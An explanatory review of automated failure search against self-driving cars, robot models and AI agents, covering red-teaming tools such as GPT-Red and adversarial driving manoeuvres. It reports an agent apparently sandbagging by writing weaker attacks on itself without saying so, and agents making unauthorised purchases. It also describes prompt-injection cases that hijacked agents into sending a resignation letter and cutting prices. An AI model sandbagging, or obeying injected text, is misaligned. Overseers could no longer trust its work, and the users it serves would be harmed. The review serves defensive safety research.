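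In *RADIUM*, Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024) extended the method to systems that rely on cameras. They had to write their own simulator because standard driving simulators didn't provide the gradients they needed. They then tested the results on a one-tenth-scale race car that drove partly using images from a depth camera.

The failures that the search predicted in simulation also occurred on the real car. The researchers then tested the original and repaired controllers under 20 random sets of conditions each. The repaired one was five times safer, though the exact factor is uncertain with so few trials. In simulation, the repaired car avoided some crashes by giving up a risky overtaking manoeuvre, but the designer may not want a car that never overtakes.

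Testers can also narrow the gap by bringing real hardware into the simulation. *MetAdv* (2025) describes a platform that sends commands from a driving simulator to a physical vehicle, so testers can run the same scenario in software and on the vehicle. This exposes problems in the vehicle's hardware, although the surrounding traffic can still be simulated.

### Robots that follow instructions

A robot that takes spoken or written instructions can fail because of how someone phrases them. *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models* (Karnik, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that searches for such phrasings. The tool gives GPT-4o a picture of the robot's surroundings and a short description of a task. GPT-4o writes several sets of instructions, and the tool keeps the most varied set. A simulated robot tries to follow them. The tool then gives GPT-4o the instructions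 that the robot failed on as examples for the next round.

The researchers first tested 3D-Diffuser, a robot model with publicly available weights, on two standard sets of tasks. On the first set, it succeeded 90% of the time with the original instructions but only 53% with the generated ones. On the second, its success rate fell from 79% to 3%. They suspect the second drop was so large because the model had learned those tasks from instructions written to a fixed template.

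Unrefined instructions also lowered the success rate of OpenVLA, a much larger model, from 76% to about 31% at picking up a drink can. Instructions refined against 3D-Diffuser also lowered the success rate of another robot model, GR-1.

The robots had trouble with uncommon words, adverbs and requests that split a task into steps. One robot could open a drawer when told to plainly, but always failed when told to grip the handle gently and pull it "towards yourself".

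Faulty instructions may have caused some of the failures. The tool relies largely on GPT-4o to write requests that describe the task correctly, and GPT-4o doesn't always do so. For the task of pushing an object into a drawer, one of the hardest examples that Karnik and colleagues list only tells the robot to find the drawer and open it. A robot that did exactly that would still have failed the test. Without a check on the instructions, the drop in success rates probably overstates how badly the robots understand language.

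Karnik and colleagues also looked for unsafe behaviour, which they defined as making objects fall off the table. The robot sometimes did this when told to, and sometimes when given a harmless instruction. They warn that a malicious user could exploit such harmless instructions, because a filter that blocks dangerous requests would let them through. They illustrate the problem with four episodes and don't estimate how often it happens.

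*RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements. The tool keeps the instruction the same but adds one hazardous or fragile object to an ordinary scene, in a place where the robot is likely to touch it. It then adjusts the object's position based on how the robot moves, until the robot does something unsafe or the tool has made ten adjustments. The tool doesn't need access to the model's internals, and the robot should still be able to complete the original task.

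Across six models, the tool caused the targeted unsafe behaviour in 65% to 95.5% of cases. Its success rate averaged more than 95% for harm that happens in a single moment, such as a collision; 89% for harm that builds up through repeated actions; and 66% for harm that requires one event to follow another.

A finished scene was less reliable when replayed once, causing the unsafe behaviour in only about 46% to 71% of runs on the model the researchers used to tune it. The headline figures therefore better measure how often the tool can find a failure than how often that failure will recur.

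More capable models were generally more likely to behave unsafely. OpenVLA completed 76.5% of ordinary tasks and behaved unsafely in 65% of the altered scenes. An improved version, OpenVLA-OFT, completed 97% and behaved unsafely in 90.5%. A plausible reason is that a weaker robot often fails before it reaches the hazard. This may also explain why OpenVLA behaved unsafely much less often than the others when the harm took several steps. If so, its lower rate is due more to incompetence than to caution, and robots won't necessarily become safer as they get better at their tasks.

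The researchers repeated the test with real robot arms, using two of the models and three tasks that the arms normally completed more than 90% of the time. They put a knife on the object the robot was supposed to pick up, or stood cups in the arm's path. In over 80% of trials, the robot grasped the knife or knocked over the cups. This confirms that the problem exists outside the simulator, but ten trials per task give only a rough idea of how common it is.

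Zhang and colleagues also used the failures they found to train a safety monitor, which reads a robot model's internal signals and stops the robot when it detects danger. In altered scenes, the monitor cut the rate of unsafe behaviour from 91% to 31% on familiar tasks and from 98% to 47% on new ones. The robot's success rate on ordinary tasks fell by 4 and 10 percentage points respectively. A collection of failures can therefore help defenders even before anyone has repaired the underlying model.

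### A fuzzer for remotely guided cars

Companies that run self-driving cars use failure search too. At Black Hat USA 2025, a security conference, three speakers from the robotaxi company Zoox presented a tool for testing remote guidance. When a Zoox car cannot determine with confidence how to proceed, for example at a construction site, it can request help from a person in an operations centre. That person can suggest a path or tell the car to stop. The car still drives itself and computes how to follow the suggestion.

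*Adversarial Fuzzer for Teleoperation Commands* (Hu, Gupta and de Nicola, 2025) tests how a car behaves when a remote operator suggests a wrong path. Engineers had been writing such tests by hand, which was too slow to cover many mistakes. The fuzzer starts with a complex real-world situation and the path suggested for it, changes the path or its timing, and runs the result in a simulator. It then uses the car's behaviour to choose the next change.

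The fuzzer produced over 50,000 variations of more than 300 situations and found three valid collisions. The speakers presented cases in which a car pulled out of a parking space, a car reversed into a junction, and a car turned right among other vehicles. They also showed how the system behaved before and after an improvement. All the collisions happened in simulation, and the results come from outdated versions of the software.

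The three collisions don't give a crash rate either, and the speakers didn't estimate how often human operators make the mistakes that the fuzzer tried. The result does show that the search saved a lot of manual work, since an engineer would be unlikely to write 50,000 test cases by hand to find three collisions.

The talk introduced the fuzzer as a way to test for mistakes. *Scenario Fuzzer*, a demonstration paper by Hu, de Nicola and colleagues from the same year, describes the fuzzer's purpose as testing resistance to malicious commands. The same test covers both mistakes and malicious commands, as in Arnaboldi's example of the rock on the road.

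Fixing a failure can take longer than finding it with a fuzzer, especially when the testers don't work for the developer. In *APSFUZZ*, Bu, Dai and colleagues (2025) built a similar tool for automated parking systems, traced the failures to five underlying causes and reported them to the developers. The developers had patched one by the time the paper came out.

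## How do the tools find failures in AI agents?

Some of the text an AI agent reads comes from strangers. If a user asks an agent to summarise unread email, the agent has to read whatever anyone has sent. A sender can exploit this through prompt injection, which means placing text in material the agent reads to make it follow someone other than its user. The agent might then forward a tax document to the sender instead of summarising it. Developers search for text that has this effect to train the agent to ignore it.

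Text is harder to search than weather and traffic because it is discrete. A tester can lower a simulated sun by one degree and see whether the car stops closer to the lorry. With text, a tester can only swap one word for another, and the swap may have no effect on the agent's behaviour or a large one. There are also too many combinations to try. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰⁰ fifty-word messages, nearly all of them gibberish.

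Some earlier tools searched this space by adjusting strings of text mathematically. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) notes that these methods often need access to the model's internals and many attempts, and that their results don't carry over easily to other models. Newer tools use a language model to search. It writes readable text, so it skips nearly all of the 10²⁰⁰ messages. It can also read the agent's response, work out why an attempt failed and revise it.

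Attacks have no natural probability, so testers keep the search realistic by writing a threat model, which describes what the attacker can see and change. For example, the attacker might control the body of one email but not the user's request or how the agent's email tool works.

### From test questions to a trained attacker

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) showed that one language model could write inputs that made another produce harmful text. They presented this as one of many tools developers would need.

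According to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), early automated testers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work. The truck search similarly kept finding the same kind of crash. OpenAI addressed the problem by rewarding the tester both for succeeding and for using strategies that differed from its past attempts.

By December 2025, OpenAI was using a trained tester on a complete agent, the one in its ChatGPT Atlas web browser, which can click and type on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the tester as a language model trained by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards for success) to find prompt injections. The tester could send a draft injection to a simulator, which ran the browser agent on it and returned a full record of the agent's reasoning and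 actions. The tester then revised the draft and tried again, several times, before settling on a final version.

OpenAI chose reinforcement learning partly because the harm may come only at the end of a long task, and reinforcement learning can handle delayed rewards. The tester led the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps. It also found strategies that hadn't appeared in OpenAI's human red teaming or in outside reports. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, and the agent instead sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the attacks and released it to all Atlas users.

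OpenAI doesn't show outsiders the full reasoning of its Atlas agent, so they have less information than the company does when they search for failures. OpenAI considers this an advantage.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

GPT-Red, which OpenAI described in July 2026, extends this approach to many kinds of agent. It learned through self-play, a form of training in which models improve by competing with each other. GPT-Red played the attacker, and a varied group of other language models played the defenders. Wallace and colleagues give the procedure for each round, which in outline is:

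1. The training program picks a defender and an ordinary task, such as a web search or a coding job, and chooses a point where outside content enters the task.
2. It gives the attacker a goal, such as making the defender leak simulated private data.
3. The attacker writes a draft, tests it on the defender, revises it and submits a final version.
4. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the threat model. A rejected attack earns nothing.
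5. The defender encounters the final version and continues its task. The attacker earns a reward if it achieved its goal, and the defender earns one if it resisted and completed the task.
6. The program updates both models based on their rewards.

Under the threat model, GPT-Red can change a single tool result or a small set of unimportant files, but not privileged files, such as those containing the user's standing instructions. It usually sees the user's latest message and the content it is about to change. Without these limits, an attacker rewarded for success could simply rewrite parts of the test that no real attacker could reach, and its successes would be uninformative.

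The defender's reward also needs two parts, one for resisting attacks and one for completing legitimate tasks, because a model that refuses every task is very hard to hijack but useless. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that the training did not affect its production model's general abilities and that the gains didn't come from refusing legitimate requests.

Like Dawson and Fan's algorithm, the procedure alternates between finding failures and repairing them, and for a similar reason. In smaller experiments by Wallace and colleagues, defenders became more robust, and did so faster, when the attacker was also learning than when it was fixed. When the researchers trained only the attacker, it did well mainly against the defender it had practised on.

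An attacker with only one opponent also tended to settle on a narrow set of strategies, so the researchers gave it many opponents. In one test with nine defenders, attacks that had worked on one didn't always work on the other eight. This suggests the attacker was targeting weaknesses specific to each defender. It also means a developer who finds no failures in one model can't assume the next model has none.

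The researchers started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. They used about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on its recent production models, and they call this the largest published safety training run. A search for vehicle failures mostly produces a list of them, but this process also produces a skilled attacker that can be used against new systems. OpenAI has chosen not to release the attacker.

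### How GPT-Red compares with human testers

OpenAI tested GPT-Red against GPT-5.1, an older model, in scenarios recreated from a 2025 prompt-injection competition for human red teamers. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human red teamers.

Part of that gap comes from being able to test drafts on the target. GPT-5.5, without GPT-Red's training, did about as well as the humans when it had to write a single attack without testing it. It did much better when it could test drafts, and GPT-Red did better still. So the comparison shows what a trained model can do with repeated access to its target, which is how a developer would use it. An outside attacker might have fewer chances to test its attacks.

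Wallace and colleagues also caution that the result doesn't mean GPT-Red is better than people in every way, because people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it never tries. The competition couldn't test that ability because its scenarios and goals were fixed in advance.

In another test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each tried to make a coding agent leak data in ten new scenarios. They progressed at a similar rate on the easier scenarios, but then GPT-5.5 stopped making progress while GPT-Red kept finding failures. Training seems to help most with failures that are hard to find, though ten scenarios and three runs per model are too few to measure the size of GPT-Red's advantage. GPT-Red also succeeded outside the laboratory, against an agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office.

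### How much safer the models became

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train the GPT-5.6 family of models, which includes GPT-5.6 Sol. The company divides prompt injections into two kinds. In a direct injection, the user tries to override the developer's instructions. In an indirect injection, the injected text arrives in third-party material, such as a web page or an email.

On OpenAI's hardest benchmark for direct injections, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best production model from four months earlier. One class of direct attack that GPT-Red's precursors discovered worked about 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and about 4% on GPT-5.6. When OpenAI ran GPT-Red against GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.05% of its direct injections succeeded.

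The 0.05% figure is the most striking of these, but it is the weakest evidence of resistance to new attackers. GPT-5.6 learned to resist injections by training on GPT-Red's attacks, so even if the test scenarios are new, it may have learned to recognise patterns specific to GPT-Red as well as prompt injection in general. In explaining why they built GPT-Red, Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that models trained on a limited set of attacks can quickly overfit to those patterns and remain vulnerable to an attacker who adapts.

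The results for GPT-5.6 vary widely with the kind of test:

| Test | What was new to the model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | The scenarios | 0.05% |
| GPT-Red's indirect injections | Some of the scenarios | 3.77% |
| GPT-Red in the 2025 competition's scenarios | The scenarios and goals | Below 4% |
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, plus unfamiliar datasets and coding tasks | Whole groups of attacks or tasks | 11% to just under 50% |
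| Human attacks from the 2025 competition | The attackers | 0% |

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports the 3.77% figure, which comes from an August update to OpenAI's results for Sol. Indirect injections therefore succeeded about 75 times as often as direct ones. They are also a bigger concern with agents, since anyone who can send an email or publish a web page can attempt one.

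The range from 11% to just under 50% probably overstates the danger. For part of the test, the researchers ranked GPT-Red's successful attacks by strength, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept entire datasets and all of the agentic coding tasks out of training. The results show that GPT-5.6 applied some of what it had learned to unfamiliar attacks, but much less reliably than one would expect from the 0.05% figure.

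The perfect score against human attacks is weaker evidence than it looks, because people wrote those attacks in 2025 for other models and had no chance to adapt them to GPT-5.6. A better test would let skilled people attack GPT-5.6 for as long as a real attacker might.

The chance that an attack on a real user succeeds also depends on how often attackers try and on the other safeguards around the model, so none of these percentages measures it directly. A low rate can mislead because attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.05% chance of success, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. At 3.77%, 15 attempts would give about a 44% chance.

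### What GPT-Red tends to miss

GPT-Red had less training on attacks that unfold over several turns of conversation or use images. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) describes it as weak at multi-turn attacks and limited at image attacks, and reports that human testers will continue to cover both. Wallace and colleagues also list jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to give help it should refuse, among the areas that received less training.

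These gaps matter especially for agents, because many of them hold long conversations or work from screenshots. A low failure rate in GPT-Red's tests is weak evidence of how often an agent fails in either case.

GPT-Red also looks only for failures that somebody causes on purpose. An agent can do harm without an attacker, for instance by misunderstanding what it has permission to do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released that September, describes a separate set of workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions, complex permissions and resources that are easy to confuse. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase, in 18.8% of cases, compared with 3.4% for GPT-6 Astra. When the agents were instructed to ask the user before certain actions, as they are by default, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0% respectively.

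### Results for the GPT-6 models

OpenAI continued the GPT-Red approach with GPT-6 Astra. In its own tests, the success rate of indirect injections fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for Astra, and 0.01% of direct injections succeeded. OpenAI describes the direct test as saturated, meaning it can no longer show much improvement.

The same report includes an outside test by Gray Swan, a company that develops red-teaming tools and evaluations. Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks from its 2026 prompt-injection competitions, covering coding, computer use and other tools. It estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would have a 27.0% chance of succeeding against GPT-5.6 Sol and an 8.5% chance against Astra.

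Converting these figures to a rate per attempt makes them easier to compare with OpenAI's. If the attempts were independent, 27.0% and 8.5% over 15 attempts would correspond to about 2.1% and 0.6% per attempt. By this rough measure, Astra was three to four times as robust as its predecessor on Gray Swan's test, but about 18 times as robust on OpenAI's.

Astra did better on both tests. Its gain was larger on OpenAI's test, as one would expect if some of the improvement were specific to GPT-Red's style of attack, although the two sets of attacks may differ in other ways too. Astra's result also comes from a version with safeguards switched on. The figure from the outside test is more useful to a buyer or regulator because OpenAI didn't train the attackers used in that test.

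OpenAI has started to keep some of its own attackers out of training as well. In its jailbreak tests, half of the fixed prompts came from an attacker that hadn't supplied any training data. A second test used attackers that adapt over several turns and that OpenAI calls "quite different from the attackers used for training". The model passes only if it never gives unsafe help in any attempt. Astra improved on earlier models in this test too, which is better evidence of general robustness than another low score against GPT-Red.

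The gains haven't been equal across the GPT-6 family. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports October figures for GPT-6 Sol, which resisted 99.99% of direct injections but only 97.13% of indirect ones. If OpenAI used the same indirect test, GPT-6 Sol failed about 14 times as often as Astra, another GPT-6 model, and was only slightly better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Anyone choosing an agent therefore needs the result for the exact model it runs on.

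### Using the tested agent as a critic

A search can be designed without any training, let alone a run on GPT-Red's scale. In October 2026, Kang, Rawls and colleagues at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the bank Capital One published such a design in *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*. They observed that most automated red teaming repeats two jobs. A critic works out why the last attack failed, and a proposer writes the next one. They asked whether the tested agent itself should do either job.

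The researchers compared three ways of dividing the work on simulated business tasks, including customer records, telecoms and coding. Within each comparison, the same model filled every role, so differences in results came from how the work was divided. An automatic judge then inspected the simulated systems to see whether the harmful action had happened, which makes the score more objective than Petri's.

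| Who explains the failure | Who writes the next attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| A separate critic | A separate attacker | 57.3% |
| The tested agent | A separate attacker | 63.2% |
| The tested agent | The tested agent | 46.2% |

The tested agent was the better critic because its session still contained everything it had seen and done, including its reasoning where the software made that available. A separate critic has to reconstruct events from a transcript. The advantage was larger for indirect injections (7.4 percentage points) than for harmful requests made directly to the agent (2.9 points). Kang and colleagues suggest that this is because indirect attacks depend more on outside content and on what happened in each tool, which are harder to summarise for a separate critic.

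The agent was a poor proposer partly because it often refused to write the next attack on itself. It refused in 47.8% of tasks, compared with 13.9% when a separate attacker wrote it. Refusals don't explain the whole drop in success rate. In one set-up based on GPT-5.1, the agent refused only 3.6% of the time, yet the success rate for direct requests fell from 85.5% to 60.6%. The researchers say this is consistent with sandbagging, in which a model does worse work than it could without saying so, but they don't treat it as proof of a motive.

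These percentages can't be compared with GPT-Red's 84% because the tasks and models were different. Most of the tests also used models that OpenAI and Google have since replaced, although the three arrangements ranked in the same order in a smaller test on GPT-5.5.

The study helps show how much a searcher gains from seeing an agent's reasoning. When Kang and colleagues hid the reasoning from the critic, the success rate for indirect injections fell from 31% to 17% on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and from 82% to 67% on GPT-5.1. This supports OpenAI's view that its private access to Atlas's reasoning gives its own tester an advantage. But a search that still succeeds on 67% of tasks without the reasoning is a serious threat, so developers can't rely only on keeping the reasoning secret to stop outsiders from finding the same failures.

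## When does a failure found in an audit become a working attack?

Some failures found in audits are useless to attackers because nobody can arrange the conditions that cause them. Auditors also have little reason to look for some failures that are easy to cause on purpose, because those failures are so rare in ordinary use. How much an audit helps an attacker depends on how many of the failures it finds can be caused on purpose, and on how much work it takes to turn one into an attack.

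### What auditors and attackers each look for

An auditor who wants failures that are both serious and realistic looks for the conditions x with the highest value of

harm(x) + log p(x)

where p(x) is how likely the conditions are in ordinary use. This is the risk-adjusted cost that Dawson and Fan's method uses. An attacker doesn't have to wait for the conditions to occur, so p(x) drops out. The attacker considers only conditions that they can create, and looks for the highest value of

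harm(x) − cost(x) − risk(x)

Cost covers money, time and equipment, and risk covers the chance of being hurt or caught.

Suppose an auditor considers three ways to make a self-driving car crash, and rates the harm of each out of 10.

| Condition | Harm | Likelihood | Audit score | Can the attacker arrange it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: glare and a stopped lorry | 8 | 0.001 | 1.1 | No |
| B: an altered road sign | 9 | One in a billion | −11.7 | Yes |
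| C: a close cut-in by another car | 7 | 0.01 | 2.4 | Yes |

The natural logarithm of 0.001 is about −6.9, so A scores 8 − 6.9, or about 1.1. The audit ranks the conditions C, A, B. If B and C cost the attacker about the same, the attacker ranks B first and C second and ignores A, so only C ranks high for both the audit and the attacker.

Fixing C therefore prevents both accidents and attacks, while fixing A mainly prevents accidents. B ranks so low in the audit that the report would probably omit it, so neither the developer nor someone who stole the report would learn about B from it. To find failures like B, the developer needs a separate search for attacks.

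The attacker's ranking depends on cost and risk. If tampering with a sign (B) carries a penalty of 3 points and cutting in (C) carries one of 0.5, B's score drops to 6 and C's to 6.5, so the attacker prefers C.

The likelihood term can also mislead the auditor. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) searched for small perception errors that would lead a simulated car's planner into a collision. They first tuned the system so that 100 random samples of typical errors caused no collisions in any scenario. The search still found errors that caused collisions, including one set with a single missed detection among about 390. Most of these errors were unusually likely under a statistical model of the car's typical errors. But when the researchers altered them slightly at random, the share that still caused a failure fell quickly.

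Both results can be true because a failure's probability depends on how wide a range of conditions causes it, as well as on the likelihood of each exact set of conditions. Suppose one failure occurs where the likelihood is 0.05 per degree of the sun's height, but only within a band 0.01 degrees wide, so its probability is 0.0005. Another occurs where the likelihood is 0.02 per degree, across a band of 5 degrees, so its probability is 0.1. The second failure is 200 times as common, yet a score based on the likelihood at a single point would rank the first higher. Narrow failures are also harder for attackers to use, because the attackers have to reproduce the conditions almost exactly.

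### ACERO, a search designed around an attacker

Song, Ozmen and colleagues at Purdue University, in *Discovering Adversarial Driving Maneuvers against Autonomous Vehicles*, describe ACERO, a tool that looks for ways to drive one car so that a nearby self-driving car crashes. They drew on US safety standards to write seven rules that the self-driving car should follow, such as staying in its lane and reacting to obstacles. For each rule, a score r measures how close the self-driving car is to breaking it, based on distance or time to collision, and falls below zero when the car breaks the rule.

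At each step, ACERO tries several moves for the attacker's car in a simulator and keeps the one that lowers r the most. It discards any move that breaks one of seven constraints on the attacker, which include obeying traffic signals, keeping a safe distance and not hitting anyone. In outline, the search

minimises r(x), subject to all seven constraints on x

This formulation contains no p(x). Constraints replace the cost and risk terms and rule out manoeuvres that would injure the attacker or make the attacker easy to blame. They probably also push the search towards the auditor's list, because a manoeuvre that breaks no traffic law looks like ordinary driving, and other drivers may do it by accident. Condition C is an example.

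A tool built for safety testing can find some of the same attacks as ACERO. In 7,000 simulated tests of two open-source driving systems, openpilot and Autoware, ACERO found 341 rule violations, nearly three-quarters of which ended with the victim hitting another vehicle, a person or an object. The violations fell into 28 kinds of manoeuvre. AV-Fuzzer, an existing safety-testing tool that was not designed around an attacker's needs, handles only car-following and lane changes, which account for 12 of the 28. It found seven of those 12.

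Finding these manoeuvres took little computing time. A desktop computer would need about 40 minutes to find a violation in openpilot and about six hours in Autoware, based on the average running times and success rates that Song and colleagues report.

Repeating the manoeuvres was harder. The researchers replayed one manoeuvre of each kind in 14 types of weather. On average, the manoeuvres worked in 36.8% of conditions against openpilot and 22.9% against Autoware. When the researchers added random errors of up to 5% to the attacker's steering, braking and acceleration, about a quarter of the replays succeeded. An attacker might accept those odds and keep trying, but each attempt on a real road adds to the risk of being seen or recorded.

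The replays also used the same simulator and driving software as the search, so they are weak evidence of what would happen with a real car. No manoeuvre crashed both driving systems, and the simulator didn't include automatic emergency braking. The researchers expect emergency braking to prevent some of the crashes but not all, partly because it often fails to detect pedestrians and cyclists. One crash stopped happening after they changed one setting in Autoware.

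Z. Berkay Celik, one of ACERO's creators, later led a project on the same problem with colleagues at two universities. In the project's final report, *Finding Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicle Stacks to Physical Adversaries*, Celik, Ukkusuri and colleagues (2025) write that, as far as they know, developers don't test for malicious physical interactions of this kind. They warn that once someone finds a harmful manoeuvre, people around the world could copy it. This is plausible because copying would require little more than a car. The replay results suggest that many copies would fail, but a large fleet running identical software would give copycats many suitable targets. Celik and colleagues leave tests on real vehicles to future work, so nobody can yet say how serious the threat is.

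### The remaining barriers

Four things can still stop a failure found in simulation from becoming an attack:

- **Access to the target.** The attacker needs the system itself, or a close copy, to practise on.
- **Simulator error.** The failure may occur only in the simulator.
- **Physical feasibility.** The attacker has to create the conditions precisely enough, in the right place and at the right time.
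- **Later safeguards.** Another sensor, a fixed rule or a human may catch the mistake before it does any harm.

The barriers compound. An attacker with a 60% chance of getting past each one, independently, would succeed about 13% of the time.

Simulator error affects auditors and attackers differently. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulated and real driving. They note that a simulator can hide real failures if it is less demanding than real driving, which gives testers false confidence, and that it can also produce failures that don't happen in reality, so engineers waste time on false alarms. An attacker who relies on a false alarm carries out an attack that fails in public. There is little evidence on which failures carry over to real driving. Only 61 of the 235 studies measured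 the gap in more than one way, for example by comparing both what the sensors detected and how the car drove.

Whether a failure found in simulation becomes a working attack on the road seems to depend partly on the type of failure. Engineers interviewed at several companies for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) said that a simulator can be good enough for testing planning but not perception, because lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour are expensive to reproduce. If they are right, condition C's cut-in should transfer to the road more reliably than condition A's glare.

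*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compared tests of a small robotic car on indoor tracks with matching tests in a digital copy of the tracks. Errors in simulating what the car perceived changed its driving more than errors in simulating how it moved. The closest substitute for a fully real test was driving the real car with virtual obstacles added to its sensor data. A developer can do this easily, but an outsider would need to get hold of the car and feed data into its sensors.

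Other failures have transferred well, such as those on Dawson and colleagues' small race car and Zhang and colleagues' robot arms, but both groups used their own equipment in their own laboratories.

Attacks on sensors are limited mainly by physical feasibility and by safeguards later in the system. *SoK* reviews 121 papers on such attacks and concludes that fooling one component doesn't necessarily harm the whole system. A printed pattern can't adapt as the car moves and the camera's view of it changes. Newer laser sensors are hard to fool with false objects at close range, and many cars combine several sensors, so an error in one may have no effect on the car's driving. But *SoK* also identifies 12 routes to physical harm that earlier work had overlooked, and supports several with small experiments. An attack that looks impractical today may therefore become practical by a different route.

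Published success rates often leave out these later stages. In *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline*, Curran, Cho and colleagues (2024) argue that studies of sensor attacks rarely establish whether the car then does anything dangerous. A reported success rate of 90% may mean only that a camera misread an image 90% of the time.

### Published sign attacks on commercial cars

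Condition B, the altered sign, is a famous attack on self-driving cars. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs could consistently fool a commercial car's sign-recognition system. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, reported much less alarming results from a larger test of three published methods for hiding signs from cameras. The test used four recent car models, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the US.

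The researchers designed the altered signs using two publicly available recognition models because they couldn't see inside the cars' software. They tested 30 combinations of method, model, sign (STOP or speed-limit) and car, running each three times. Twenty-eight combinations never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests of whether the attacks transferred to unfamiliar models.

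The other two combinations worked every time, and both hid STOP signs from the same car model. The 6.67% figure is therefore a poor estimate of the danger to any particular car. An attacker who picked one of the 30 combinations at random would probably fail, but one who had rented the vulnerable model and tested the signs first could expect to succeed. In the toy example, where B's harm is 9, the expected harm would be about 0.6 (9 × 0.0667) for the first attacker and close to 9 for the second. Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented their own test cars, so an attacker could get access to a consumer vehicle without much difficulty.

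The researchers attributed some of the failed attacks to the cars' memory of signs, which may not have been designed as a safeguard. Three of the four cars kept a detected sign in memory for at least a minute, until they had driven past it. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the camera could recognise the sign. If it works 90% of the time at each of ten independent moments, the sign stays hidden throughout only about 35% of the time. The same memory makes it easier to make a car detect a sign that isn't there, because one mistake is enough. Over ten independent moments, an attack that works only 10% of the time at each would succeed at least once in about 65% of cases.

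But memory can't be the whole explanation. The car vulnerable to two of the attacks remembered STOP signs, and the only car without this kind of memory resisted every attack. Differences between the cars' recognition software and the public models probably matter too.

The tests took place at 5 miles per hour in a car park. A slow car has more time to recognise a sign, so the attacks might succeed more often at normal speeds, although a faster-changing view could make them less reliable. The study counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign to the driver, which is a less serious failure than a crash.

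### An attack on an office vending machine

OpenAI tested GPT-Red, its automated attacker, on a live AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of the system and a simulated agent that closely matched the real one. GPT-Red could send attacks to the simulated agent, see which tools that agent used in response, and revise its attempts. It then attacked the live agent with what it had developed and met all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordering a new item worth more than $100 and offering it for $0.50, and cancelling another customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and new safeguards were being tested when it announced the results.

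In this test, most of the barriers were low or missing. GPT-Red had a close copy of the target to practise on. The simulation did not need to model roads, lighting or tyres, since both agents were software that responded to text. Creating the harmful conditions only required sending a message. One safeguard seems to have held. The machine did not allow prices below $0.50, which capped the loss on each item even after the agent had been fooled.

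GPT-Red practised on a near-replica of its target, whereas Wang and colleagues designed their signs against models that may have had little in common with the software in the cars, and didn't adapt the signs after seeing how the cars responded. Because of this difference, the two studies don't show that attacks transfer between software systems but not between physical ones.

How closely the practice target matches the real one may therefore matter as much as whether the target is physical. If so, a developer should be as careful with an accurate simulator or a test copy of an agent as with the list of failures. Software is still easier to practise on, because anyone with an account can often make many attempts on a deployed agent from a distance and with little effort, while someone practising on a moving car has to be near it.

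The test was also small, with one vending machine and three goals, and an outsider might not have had such a good copy or been able to see the agent's tool calls. The result shows that an attack developed in simulation can work on a live agent, but not how often an outsider would find one.

### Does leaving out the complete attack limit the risk?

*False Prophets* studies agents that use a world model to predict what a command will do before running it on a real computer. If the prediction is wrong, the agent may approve a harmful command. The paper's ethics statement rates the risk of the work as limited for two reasons. An attacker would still have to choose a suitable failure and build a complete attack around it, and as far as the researchers know, no publicly available agent relies on a world model yet.

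However, the paper gives an attacker much of the information needed to choose a failure. It sorts failures into seven categories and measures how often two world models make mistakes in each. The researchers also released 700 test scripts and the code that generated and checked them. They wrote the scripts with a free language model, and an appendix says this shows "the ease with which an attacker could mount the presented attack". That claim is hard to reconcile with the reassurance in the ethics statement, unless "attack" means only causing a wrong prediction.

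The better of the two world models predicted the wrong output for 52% of the scripts, but many of those mistakes would be harmless, such as getting the current time wrong. An attacker needs a mistake that conceals something damaging and a way to get the script to the agent. The study leaves out that delivery step because it varies between applications, and it doesn't measure how many of the 700 scripts could be turned into an attack that works from start to finish.

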